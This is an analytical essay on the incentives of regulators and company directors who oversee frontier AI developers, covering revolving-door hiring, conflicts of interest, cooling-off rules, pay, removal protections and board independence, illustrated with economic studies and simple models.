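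Emery and Faccio cite a similar result from American states. In a 2020 study, Tenekedjieva found that 38% of state insurance commissioners moved to the insurance industry when their terms ended, and that those who did had been more lenient. Oversight was stricter in states whose laws limited such moves.

### Why the results differ

Two of these studies, both about SEC lawyers, can both be right even though they appear to contradict each other, because they measured different things. DeHaan and colleagues looked at how hard lawyers fought cases the agency had already decided to bring, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at how much enforcement the lawyers started. A lawyer who hopes to move to private practice might perform brilliantly in court, where future employers are watching, and still leave awkward cases unopened. Much of the disagreement between the studies can be explained by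 who the next employer is, what it can observe, and how much the official can decide alone.

| Officials | Typical next employer | What that employer can observe | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyers | Law firms | Performance in open court | Tougher |
| Agency heads | Companies | Published rules and penalties | Tougher, with more complex rules |
| Patent examiners | Law firms that file patents | Every decision on every application | More lenient |
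| Federal staff below the pay threshold | Often lobbying firms | Contacts and reputation | More lenient |

A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more work when the SEC is active, so it has little reason to reject job applicants who were tough regulators there. A company has more reason to reject an official who supervised it strictly, because it would have paid any fines. Patent law firms fall in between, since they don't defend clients against the patent office but do want it to grant their clients' applications.

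Discretion matters because officials can only do favours they have the power to grant. A patent examiner decides most applications alone, but an agency head needs staff, lawyers and often the White House to agree before changing a rule, and a sudden drop in enforcement would attract attention. Quiet decisions made by one person, such as whether to ask for a second round of tests, are the easiest to trade for a later job.

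The results for the public are worst when prospective employers can judge an official's skill separately from their leniency, because the official can then demonstrate skill while still being lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that patent firms can read an examiner's replies to all applicants, and that an examiner can show a sophisticated grasp of an application's weaknesses and then grant it anyway.

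By these criteria, a government evaluator of AI models is in a risky position. The evaluator's most likely next employer is one of five to ten developers, and the evaluator may be testing models from all of them. Results are often open to interpretation, and the developer sees them while the public usually does not. However, developers pay well for people who can find serious flaws in models before criminals do, so a technical evaluator who finds one may become more attractive to them. Finding flaws could then help an evaluator's job prospects, while recommending a delay because of those flaws could hurt them. An agency could take advantage of this by having different people run the tests and decide how to act on the results.

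### Moves between government and AI developers

No one has yet measured whether later jobs change how officials treat AI developers, but there are records of who moved where. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) reported on 27 people who had led AI work at federal agencies and found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. That fits Duchin and Wang's finding that agency heads were more than twice as likely to enter the private sector after leaving office if they had worked there before. This suggests that recruitment may matter as much as restrictions on later jobs. But chief AI officers mainly manage their own agencies' use of AI, so most had little chance to favour a developer.

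The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence on government, keeps the largest public count of former officials who have moved to the AI industry. By August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to work in the industry. The group openly criticizes such hiring. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) calls it another tool in the industry's toolbox, and a companion list is titled "AI Villains".

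The names are useful, but the total of 98 is easy to misread. The researchers searched for former officials at AI companies, so they cannot say what share of all departing officials took such jobs. The total also includes former officials at chip makers, consultants and venture capital firms, as well as at developers. Many of the 98 would have left government anyway. Duchin and Wang found that when a new party takes the presidency, top regulators who do not support it are about twice as likely as usual to move to the private sector. Even the Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay.

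Several people who worked directly on frontier AI in government later joined AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department testing center now called CAISI), went to Anthropic. So did Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Dean Ball, an architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Ball also co-wrote, with Ramakrishnan, the proposal to regulate frontier developers as companies instead of regulating each model.

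As of October, Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials in 2026 and OpenAI had appointed at least three, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, now heads Anthropic's strategy for computing power. Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the White House's cyber director, joined OpenAI's national security policy team. Anthropic also appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board.

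Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Cailian Press that AI developers know the administration can hurt them through government contracts, export controls and supply-chain rulings, and is willing to do so. Anthropic had learned this when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. If she is right, developers make these appointments to gain contacts and good relations more than leniency or technical skill. Officials would then be valuable to them because the White House trusts them. That may reward loyalty to the president above all, and it would make officials reluctant to quarrel with a company the president likes.

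Contacts also lose value when a new administration takes office. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's recruitment of former Biden staff aggravated Trump officials working on AI. A developer that wants contacts in both parties will therefore keep hiring from each outgoing administration, so current officials can expect demand for former officials to last.

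*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves from foreign spies. The public benefits if this makes it harder for a hostile government to steal a dangerous model. But the director of national intelligence now leads the White House task force on AI, so his staff may be helping to oversee companies that are recruiting them.

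People also move from industry into government. Scott Kupor, co-chair of the task force, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI (Common Dreams lists him among several officials who used to work there). Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, came from the data company Palantir and went back to it (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, July 2026). An official who expects to return to a particular company has more reason to please it than one who hopes for a job somewhere in the industry.

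A past employer can also count against a regulator. The testing center dismissed its director, Collin Burns, within days in April 2026. Burns had come from Anthropic, and *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that officials forced Burns out for that reason while the administration was fighting the company. Burns had no time to show any bias, and the center lost a director who knew how a frontier developer works. Other specialists at Anthropic learned that they too might be dismissed within days of taking a government job.

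Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch an industry standards body by early 2027, which may give officials another place to work after they leave their posts. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its organisers have considered several well-known figures for chief executive. Former officials would be obvious candidates for its senior posts. A regulator who moved there might still need the developers' approval to get the job, even though no developer would be the employer.

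### Investments held in office

The prospect of a later job can make an official either stricter or more lenient. Owning shares in a developer gives an official a reason to be lenient towards it, because shareholders nearly always gain when the company avoids a penalty or a delay. If a strict decision would lower the share price by 5%, an official with $1 million of shares would lose $50,000 by making it. The same official would also gain from being strict with the company's competitors.

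American law restricts regulators' investments more than their later jobs. Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. A CAISI evaluator in job talks with OpenAI must therefore stop working on OpenAI's models, but one who only hopes for an offer can continue. The law does not apply to the president, and it applies more readily to decisions about identifiable companies or industries than to broad policy.

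An official with a conflict can sell the investment, step aside from the decision, or ask for a waiver. Most officials can get a waiver only if the person who appointed them finds that the investment is too small to be likely to affect their work. Members of federal advisory committees can also get one if the need for their services outweighs the conflict.

The main test of these rules in AI is the case of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in early 2025. He sold many of his holdings, and the White House counsel's office gave him waivers for both subjects because it judged that his remaining holdings were not substantial enough to matter. That decision may have been correct, but the president's lawyers made it about the president's adviser, and nobody outside the executive branch had to agree.

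Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) argues that Sacks stood to gain a great deal from deregulation. It criticizes him for remaining a special government employee until March 2026, well over 130 days after his appointment. That status is meant for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. The limit counts days worked, not calendar days, so the dates alone do not prove a breach. In March, Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

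The tracker also repeats reports that in May 2026 Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg persuaded the president to drop an executive order on frontier models, which later returned in a weaker form. Sacks openly opposed heavy regulation, and the president presumably chose him partly for that reason. In the formula, his *t*₀ was already low, so selling all his shares would have removed the conflict of interest without changing his advice.

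Officials can also be tied to an AI company through an outside employer or funder. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a Biden adviser, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research center that Matheny had founded. Matheny used a law that lets agencies borrow staff from outside organizations. A nonprofit with links to both men received money from a major investor in Anthropic, and critics called this a conflict of interest. The men's connection to Anthropic runs through both the nonprofit and the investor, and it does not show that anyone was paid to favour the company. A rule strict enough to forbid such connections would exclude many of the academics who know most about AI, since a few wealthy donors fund much of the field.

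Governments that are reluctant to forbid a conflict of interest often require officials to disclose it. An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) gives a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated, and they did so more when the conflict was disclosed. Participants discounted the disclosed advice, but by too little, and their guesses were worse than when the conflict was not disclosed.

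Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned, and that they also inflate their figures to offset the discount they expect. Disclosure leaves listeners worse off whenever it increases the exaggeration by more than it increases the discount. Listeners who cannot judge how much to discount are in the worst position, and they include most people who hear an AI investor explain why a safety rule is unnecessary.

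The experiment is a limited guide to government because its participants could respond only by changing their guess and had no second adviser. A journalist or an ethics lawyer who reads an official's financial disclosure can demand that the official step aside. Disclosure is therefore more useful when it triggers a rule, such as automatic removal from decisions about the company concerned, than when the public must work out how much to distrust the official.

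### Cooling-off periods and the supply of experts

A cooling-off period bars former officials from working for the industry they regulated, or only from lobbying for it, for a set time after they leave office. The one-year federal ban on contact is a mild version, because senior officials can still join a developer the day after they resign and advise its lobbyists on whom to contact.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted an economic model to their data to estimate what other rules would do, compared with the present one-year restriction.

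| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the chance that lenient officials are caught and reprimanded | −50% | −4.1% |

Dividing the second column by the third gives roughly how much leniency each option removes for each 1% of recruits lost. The existing one-year restriction removes 8.5%, a second year would remove only 3.8%, and better detection would remove about 12%. Longer restrictions do little in the model because employees can avoid them by staying below the pay threshold. Closing that loophole would make the restriction stronger but would also reduce recruitment further.

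These percentages describe the federal workforce as a whole, and AI specialists are unlikely to behave like its average member. Suppose a specialist can earn $200,000 a year at an agency and $1 million at a developer. A one-year ban on working for any developer would cost that person up to $800,000, twice what the agency would pay over a two-year stay. Few specialists would take the agency job on those terms. The present rule costs them almost nothing, because developers want them to work on models, not to call former colleagues. But that means it also does little to stop a technical evaluator from trying to please a developer. The rule fits policy officials better, since their contacts are a large part of their value to an employer.

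Opponents of strict rules can fairly say that the government is already short of these experts. Tabakovic and Wollmann's results are among the strongest evidence of favouritism, but the two warn against treating those results as a case for cooling-off periods, because examiners who favour some firms may still do better work overall than their replacements would. The government has caused some of the shortage itself. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* notes that many recent AI recruits were easy to fire when mass dismissals began in February 2025 because they were still on probation. If the government also bars the experts it dismisses from working in their field, it will find few people willing to replace them.

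Narrower rules would block fewer unrelated moves. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives at America's 500 leading listed companies had come from government. Only 128 had moved within the sector where they had worked as officials. A blanket ban would therefore block almost three moves to other sectors for every move within the same sector, where a conflict of interest is the obvious worry. The three writers recommend different restrictions for different agencies and roles. For AI, a rule might bar the official who decides on a developer's launch from joining that developer for a year or two, but leave junior testers free to join. The agency could also pay the official during the wait, so that the public would bear the cost instead of the official.

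The rule should cover contracts as well as safety decisions, because developers sell to the government that oversees them. Emery and Faccio found that companies were 74% to 87% more likely to win a contract from an agency in the years after hiring someone straight from it. Those companies were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts afterwards, and obtained larger price increases when they did. Emery and Faccio found no such gain when the official had been out of government for more than two years. This partly supports a two-year wait, although officials who take longer to join a company may differ in other ways.

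Better detection looks like the most cost-effective measure in the model, but it would work differently for AI. Researchers found the bias among patent examiners by comparing a million decisions, while an AI agency may evaluate only a few dozen models a year, too few to expose a lenient evaluator statistically. A second team could instead rerun a sample of tests without seeing the first team's conclusions, and read the files on concerns that officials decided not to pursue. An evaluator who knew that someone might repeat the test would be less able to offer leniency to a future employer.

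Requiring officials to sell their shares usually burdens them less than restricting their careers, because they can reinvest in a broad fund. Federal law also lets most officials postpone the capital gains tax when the government tells them to sell, though not special government employees such as Sacks. But people who come from the developers may have their wealth in private-company shares that they cannot easily sell or would forfeit by leaving. The usual alternative is for them to recuse themselves from decisions about that company. Because the agency would oversee only five to ten developers, a specialist who has worked at two of them could be excluded from 20% to 40% of its work, including work on the models they understand best.

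## How regulators are paid, funded, appointed and removed

An agency cannot control what a developer might later pay its officials, but it does decide what they earn now, what counts as good work and how easily they can lose their posts. Most agencies pay officials a flat salary rather than paying them for results the way a company pays its salespeople, and economic theory gives a good reason for this.

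### Why a bonus can make a regulator worse

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and clear writing. In the model, a bonus affects how workers divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work. The harder it is to measure one task, the smaller the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for time. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the work accurately and the worker would respond to a bonus.

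An AI agency can count the reviews its evaluators finish but not the disasters they prevent. Suppose an evaluator has ten hours, and spends *x* hours finishing standard reviews and 10 − *x* looking for dangers that the standard tests miss. The public needs both, because a standard review alone can miss a new danger, and a search that never leads to a finished review changes no decision. Let the value to the public be *x*(10 − *x*) points. The best split is then five hours on each task, worth 25 points, and an evaluator who cares about the work and earns a flat salary has no reason to choose a different one.

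Now suppose the agency pays a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour's worth of finished reviews. If the evaluator values each point of public benefit at $10, their best choice is *x* = 5 + *b*/20.

| Bonus per hour of reviews | Hours on reviews | Hours on probing | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $20 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| $60 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| $100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a bonus of $60 an hour, the agency pays $480 in bonuses and the public gets 36% less than it would under a flat salary. An evaluator who didn't care about the outcome would spend all ten hours on reviews for a bonus of one dollar. The example leaves out the usual argument for bonuses, which is that people may work longer or harder to earn them. A flat salary is best only if officials do a reasonable day's work without a bonus, so it depends on hiring conscientious people.

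Bonuses can also lead to cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. An evaluator with a quota could do something similar by choosing tests that a model will finish quickly. The reward for reporting bad results in Laffont and Tirole's model would similarly draw evaluators towards problems that are easy to document.

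Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI agency could have one team run the standard tests, with targets for speed and accuracy, while a second team, on a flat salary with no quota, looks for new kinds of failure. Under their model, employers should restrict outside activities most for workers whose performance is hardest to measure, so the second team should face the strictest limits on paid consulting.

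### Blame for approving and blame for blocking

Praise and blame can influence an official as much as a bonus does. Drug regulators have a reason to delay approvals because they are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and their families complain, while patients who would have recovered with a delayed drug rarely know it. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring drug makers to prove that their products worked had cut the supply of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them.

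The bias varies. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) concluded that the standards of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were too strict for deadly diseases with few treatments and too loose for some milder ones. Victims of delay can also make themselves visible. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA in 1988, and the agency soon made it easier for dying patients to get new drugs.

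A short formula helps to show whether the same bias would appear in AI. Let *q* be the chance that a new model is dangerous. The official loses *A* for approving a dangerous model and *D* for blocking a safe one. Approval is the official's better choice if *qA* < (1 − *q*)*D*, that is, if

*q* < *D* / (*A* + *D*).

If blame for a harmful approval is ten times as bad as blame for a needless delay, an official will approve a model only when the chance that it is dangerous is below about 9%. The public's threshold depends on the actual harm and benefit. If a dangerous model would do twice as much harm as a safe one would do good, the public would want approval whenever that chance was below 33%, so this official is too strict.

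Political pressure to win an AI race raises *D*, an official's loss from blocking a safe model. If the White House would dismiss the official for slowing an American company, *D* may exceed *A*, the loss from approving a dangerous model. If *D* is twice *A*, the official approves models with up to a 67% chance of being dangerous, so the bias shifts from blocking to approval.

For a large enough disaster, the official is too lenient even without political pressure. If the possible harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the highest chance of disaster worth accepting falls to about 0.1% for the public but stays at 9% for the official, because the official can lose no more than a career. The fear of blame that makes drug regulators slow may therefore make an AI regulator too cautious about ordinary harms but not cautious enough about catastrophes.

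American policy in 2026 has mostly favoured speed. But in June, according to 张, in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the order at the end of the month, once Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The episode shows that a government in an AI race can still block a product, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic over other matters, so it is poor evidence of how the administration would treat a company it liked.

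### Deadlines

Deadlines give regulators a crude incentive to favor speed, because lateness is easy to see while mistakes may take years to appear. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before those dates. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need serious new warnings.

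FDA staff disputed the data, and difficult applications tend to take longest anyway, which could explain some of the pattern. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger 2012 study. The multitask model predicts this pattern when an agency's funding depends on meeting deadlines.

Review deadlines would be especially risky for AI if a developer could release its model whenever the agency missed one. The developer would then benefit from sending its test results late and in a form that takes weeks to read. A safer rule would start the review period only when the developer's submission is complete, pause it while the agency waits for answers, and let officials extend it if they give a written reason. Some deadline is still useful because an official who fears blame might otherwise never decide.

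### Fees and competition between regulators

Industry fees can give an agency a steady income without annual budget fights in the legislature, but they become dangerous when a company can switch to another regulator and take its fees with it. The Office of Thrift Supervision lived on fees from the American savings banks it supervised, and a Senate investigation found that one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the agency's supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

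One bad agency is weak evidence about competition between regulators in general, because weak banks may seek out weak regulators. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners give the same banks. American law requires the two to take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The bank cannot choose who comes next, so any consistent difference between the ratings must come from the examiners. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample was banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010.

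Federal and state examiners applied the same rules and gave each bank a score for its overall condition. Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower the score. State examiners partly reversed the federal decisions by raising scores more often. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, which suggests that the stricter examiners made them acknowledge their problems. Banks also made their accounts look slightly better before federal visits, so the true difference is probably larger than measured.

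States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners also had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the prospect of later industry jobs explained the leniency. State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. An official can therefore be lenient out of concern for local jobs, without any prospect of personal gain. California's officials could be similarly tempted to go easy on the AI developers based there.

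Before 1994 both examiners inspected the bank in every period, and supervision became more lenient when they began to alternate. Using several evaluators can therefore discourage silence if any one of them can raise an alarm, but a lenient evaluator does harm if it can replace a strict one or reverse its findings. If CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and its British counterpart both test a model, each should publish its own conclusion. Letting the developer choose one of them would repeat the mistake of letting savings banks choose their regulator.

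With only five to ten frontier developers, an agency that divided its costs equally would get 10% to 20% of its income from each. The fees are tolerable if the law sets them by formula, every developer must pay them regardless of the agency's decisions, and no rival agency can offer lower ones. The legislature can also help by guaranteeing a minimum budget, so that the agency does not have to cut staff when a developer leaves the market.

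### How much discretion inspectors should have

One remedy for capture is to cut officials' discretion, for example by not letting inspectors choose whom to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the drawbacks of such a rule with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

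The extra inspections barely improved compliance. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits the regulator chose, because local officials already had a good idea of which plants were dirtiest. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit the worst suspects ten times. Using a model of the regulator's choices fitted to the data, the four economists estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

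Patent examiners used their discretion to favour future employers, and Gujarat's inspectors used theirs to find the worst plants. Both results are possible because an official can use the same knowledge to catch offenders or to spare them. An agency overseeing AI could let evaluators choose most of their tests and assign the rest at random. The random tests would show the agency what its evaluators were missing or ignoring. The agency should also require a written reason when an evaluator drops a concern.

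Gujarat's inspectors had some experience of which plants polluted. An AI evaluator has much less experience with a new kind of model, so choosing models to test at random, rather than by judgment, should lose less than it would in Gujarat. But each developer has only a handful of important models, so an agency can test them all. Its discretion then matters mainly in choosing what to test for.

### Who can dismiss a regulator

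An official who can be dismissed at any time has to consider what the person who can dismiss them wants. Legislatures have traditionally addressed this with fixed terms and "for-cause" protection, which allows dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that protection from the heads of regulatory commissions. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 because her service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the law protecting her was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent.

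The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him. This accountability argument is serious, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The Court also observed that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress, which suggests that making a regulator independent of one overseer may only make it dependent on another.

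The ruling concerned one commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, are an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld their protection because of the Fed's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

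The Court did not settle how its ruling affects lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was exceptionally broad and did not exempt civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. A government evaluator who gives a favoured company's model a bad result therefore cannot be sure how long those precedents will protect their job.

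If Congress creates an AI regulator, it will probably have to choose between giving the agency power over companies and protecting its leaders from removal. The Supreme Court counts making binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power, so the president could probably fire the head of an agency with these powers at will. Congress might still be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tested models and published the results, since that might not be executive power, but such a body could not stop a model's release.

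The Congressional Research Service lists other ways to limit presidential control, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority for a commission to act. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would let the two minority members block a decision. If the rule covered enforcement, it would help developers, because those two members could block action against them. For AI, the rule should instead apply to decisions that relax oversight, such as closing an investigation or granting an exemption. States can still protect their own officials, since the ruling concerns only the president's powers.

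CAISI has never had an independent head. Chris Fall resigned as its director in July 2026 after about three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November.

The reason for Fall's departure is not known, so it is not evidence that anyone punished him for strictness. But rapid turnover is harmful whatever the cause. A director who expects to stay three months has little reason to begin a year-long investigation, and staff have little reason to challenge a developer when the next director may not support them. The center also lost influence. 张 notes that it had no central role in the order against Anthropic's models in June, and that the White House left it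 out of the published list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a July programme for coordinating information on software flaws.

ABC News reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports. By then OpenAI had called for more money and support for the center. A developer may gain from a competent official tester, which can reassure customers. The developer may also prefer a weak federal body that tests by agreement to a strong state one. Either way, the center needs a budget and a director that do not depend on a developer's goodwill.

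### The pay gap

The figures below show how far public pay falls short of what developers offer. They are from 2025 and cover somewhat different jobs, so they are only a rough guide.

| Employer | Pay in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Ordinary ceiling of $195,200 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 advertised for researchers |
| EU AI Office | Contract specialists start at roughly €50,000, before allowances |
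| Anthropic | $315,000 to $560,000 advertised for research on how models work internally, before shares |

The British institute adds a technical allowance to the basic civil service salary. At the top of its pay range, the salary was about £69,000 and the allowance £76,000. The total of about £145,000 was still well below the bottom of Anthropic's range. The institute has nevertheless recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay is not the only attraction. Some specialists want to work on public safety, and an institute with early access to many companies' models can offer research that no single developer can.

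American agencies can get permission to pay more for a few critical posts, and Congress has long let financial regulators use higher pay scales than other agencies. Paying 50 AI specialists $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which is two and a half times CAISI's whole budget but very little compared with the cost of a frontier model. The bigger obstacle is political, because these specialists would earn more than the ministers or cabinet secretaries they worked for.

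A high flat salary avoids the problem with bonuses because it does not reward one task over another. It may also discourage bribery. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that law enforcers should be paid more than they could earn elsewhere, so that corrupt officers would risk losing the extra pay. Their argument depends on the government dismissing people for corruption. If a president can dismiss officials for any reason, a salary far above their other options makes them more obedient to the president as well as more honest. AI specialists have good prospects elsewhere, which partly protects them from this pressure but might also tempt them to please a developer. Higher pay therefore works best when combined with job security.

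### Inspectors who stay with one company

Bank supervisors monitor large banks all year by reading internal reports, attending meetings and questioning staff. Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) proposes a similar system for AI. Some of the worst dangers may arise before a release, when a company uses a new model for its own research, and an agency that tests only finished products would catch them too late. Continuous access also makes it harder for a developer to prepare for a known test.

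In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Supervising five frontier AI developers at that rate would take 75 to 100 people. The EU AI Office has 36 evaluation staff, or about seven per developer if they did nothing else. A government that wanted this level of supervision could afford it for so few companies, but no AI agency currently has the staff.

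A team that spends years supervising one company learns which reports to distrust and whom to ask. It also makes friends there, which raises the risk of cultural capture, especially because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in confidence. The usual remedy is to rotate supervisors. Wills suggests doing this at least every five years, along with examinations that compare several companies on one issue and reviews by people from outside the team.

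Five years is a long time in AI, where a model can become obsolete within months. Moving everyone every year would be worse, because each team would leave just as it began to understand the company. An agency could instead replace a third of each team every year. Nobody would stay longer than three years, and after the first changes, two-thirds of the team would always have at least a year's experience. New members would also read their predecessors' files, which would discourage supervisors from doing the company favours that the files could reveal.

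Rotation can also go wrong, as it did when lenient state bank examiners alternated with strict federal ones. Rotating supervisors between teams within one agency avoids this problem only if the teams apply the same standard. Supervisors don't need to be based at the company. British bank supervisors generally work from their own offices, while American ones often work inside the largest banks. AI supervisors can handle most meetings and records remotely, but may have to do close examinations of a model on the developer's premises to reduce the risk of the model being stolen.

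## Who appoints and removes directors, and what directors stand to gain

Company directors, like officials, have to consider the wishes of whoever can replace them. At most American companies, that means the shareholders. When Anthropic explained in 2023 why it wanted a different arrangement, it listed the ways company law makes directors answer to shareholders: shareholders elect and remove directors, only shareholders can sue them for failing in their duties, and companies often pay them in shares. People whom a product might harm have none of these powers.

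Shareholders of a large company rarely pick the candidates for its board. The board usually proposes one name for each seat, the chief executive often has a say in the choice, and the shareholders approve it. A director who wants to stay may therefore care more about the chief executive's goodwill than about the shareholders'.

### How a successful chief executive weakens the board

In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach explain why boards tend to lose their independence when a company does well. In their model, the board does not know how able the chief executive is and learns from the company's results. It can also investigate, which takes effort, and dismiss the chief executive if it finds bad news. Independent directors investigate more, so the chief executive would rather have fewer of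 them. After good results, the chief executive is hard to replace and can bargain for higher pay and less independent directors.

Suppose the board expects the present chief executive to add $10 billion to the company's value over the next few years. It expects a replacement to add $7 billion, and the change to cost $1 billion. Keeping the chief executive is then worth $10 billion − ($7 billion − $1 billion), or $4 billion. If the board and the chief executive split this gain evenly, the chief executive can win concessions that cost the company up to $2 billion, such as the appointment of a friend to the next vacant board seat. If a bad year lowers the board's expectation from $10 billion to $6 billion, the gain falls to zero and the chief executive has no bargaining power.

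The model predicts that boards become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, and that they add independent directors after poor results. This happens without corruption, because shareholders accept weaker supervision to keep an able manager. But the people who might suffer from an unsafe AI model have no say in that decision. A chief executive who releases AI models quickly may also look more able than a careful one until something goes wrong, and so gain power over the board when it has the most reason to object.

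### What a director's shares do

Suppose a director holds $5 million of shares in a frontier developer, and a six-month delay to fix a safety problem would cut the share price by 10%. Voting for the delay costs the director $500,000. If the delay would also spare 300 million people, including the director, expected harm worth $3 billion in total, the director's own part of that benefit is about $10.

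Shares give directors some reason to be careful, because an accident would hurt the company. If an accident would cut the share price by 60% and the delay would prevent it, the director gains from the delay when the chance of an accident is above about 17%. But a share price cannot fall by more than 100%, so even if the accident would destroy the company and kill millions of people, a director who thought only about the shares would oppose the delay unless the chance of an accident was above 10%. The threat of lawsuits can make smaller accidents more expensive for the company, but it cannot lower that 10% threshold.

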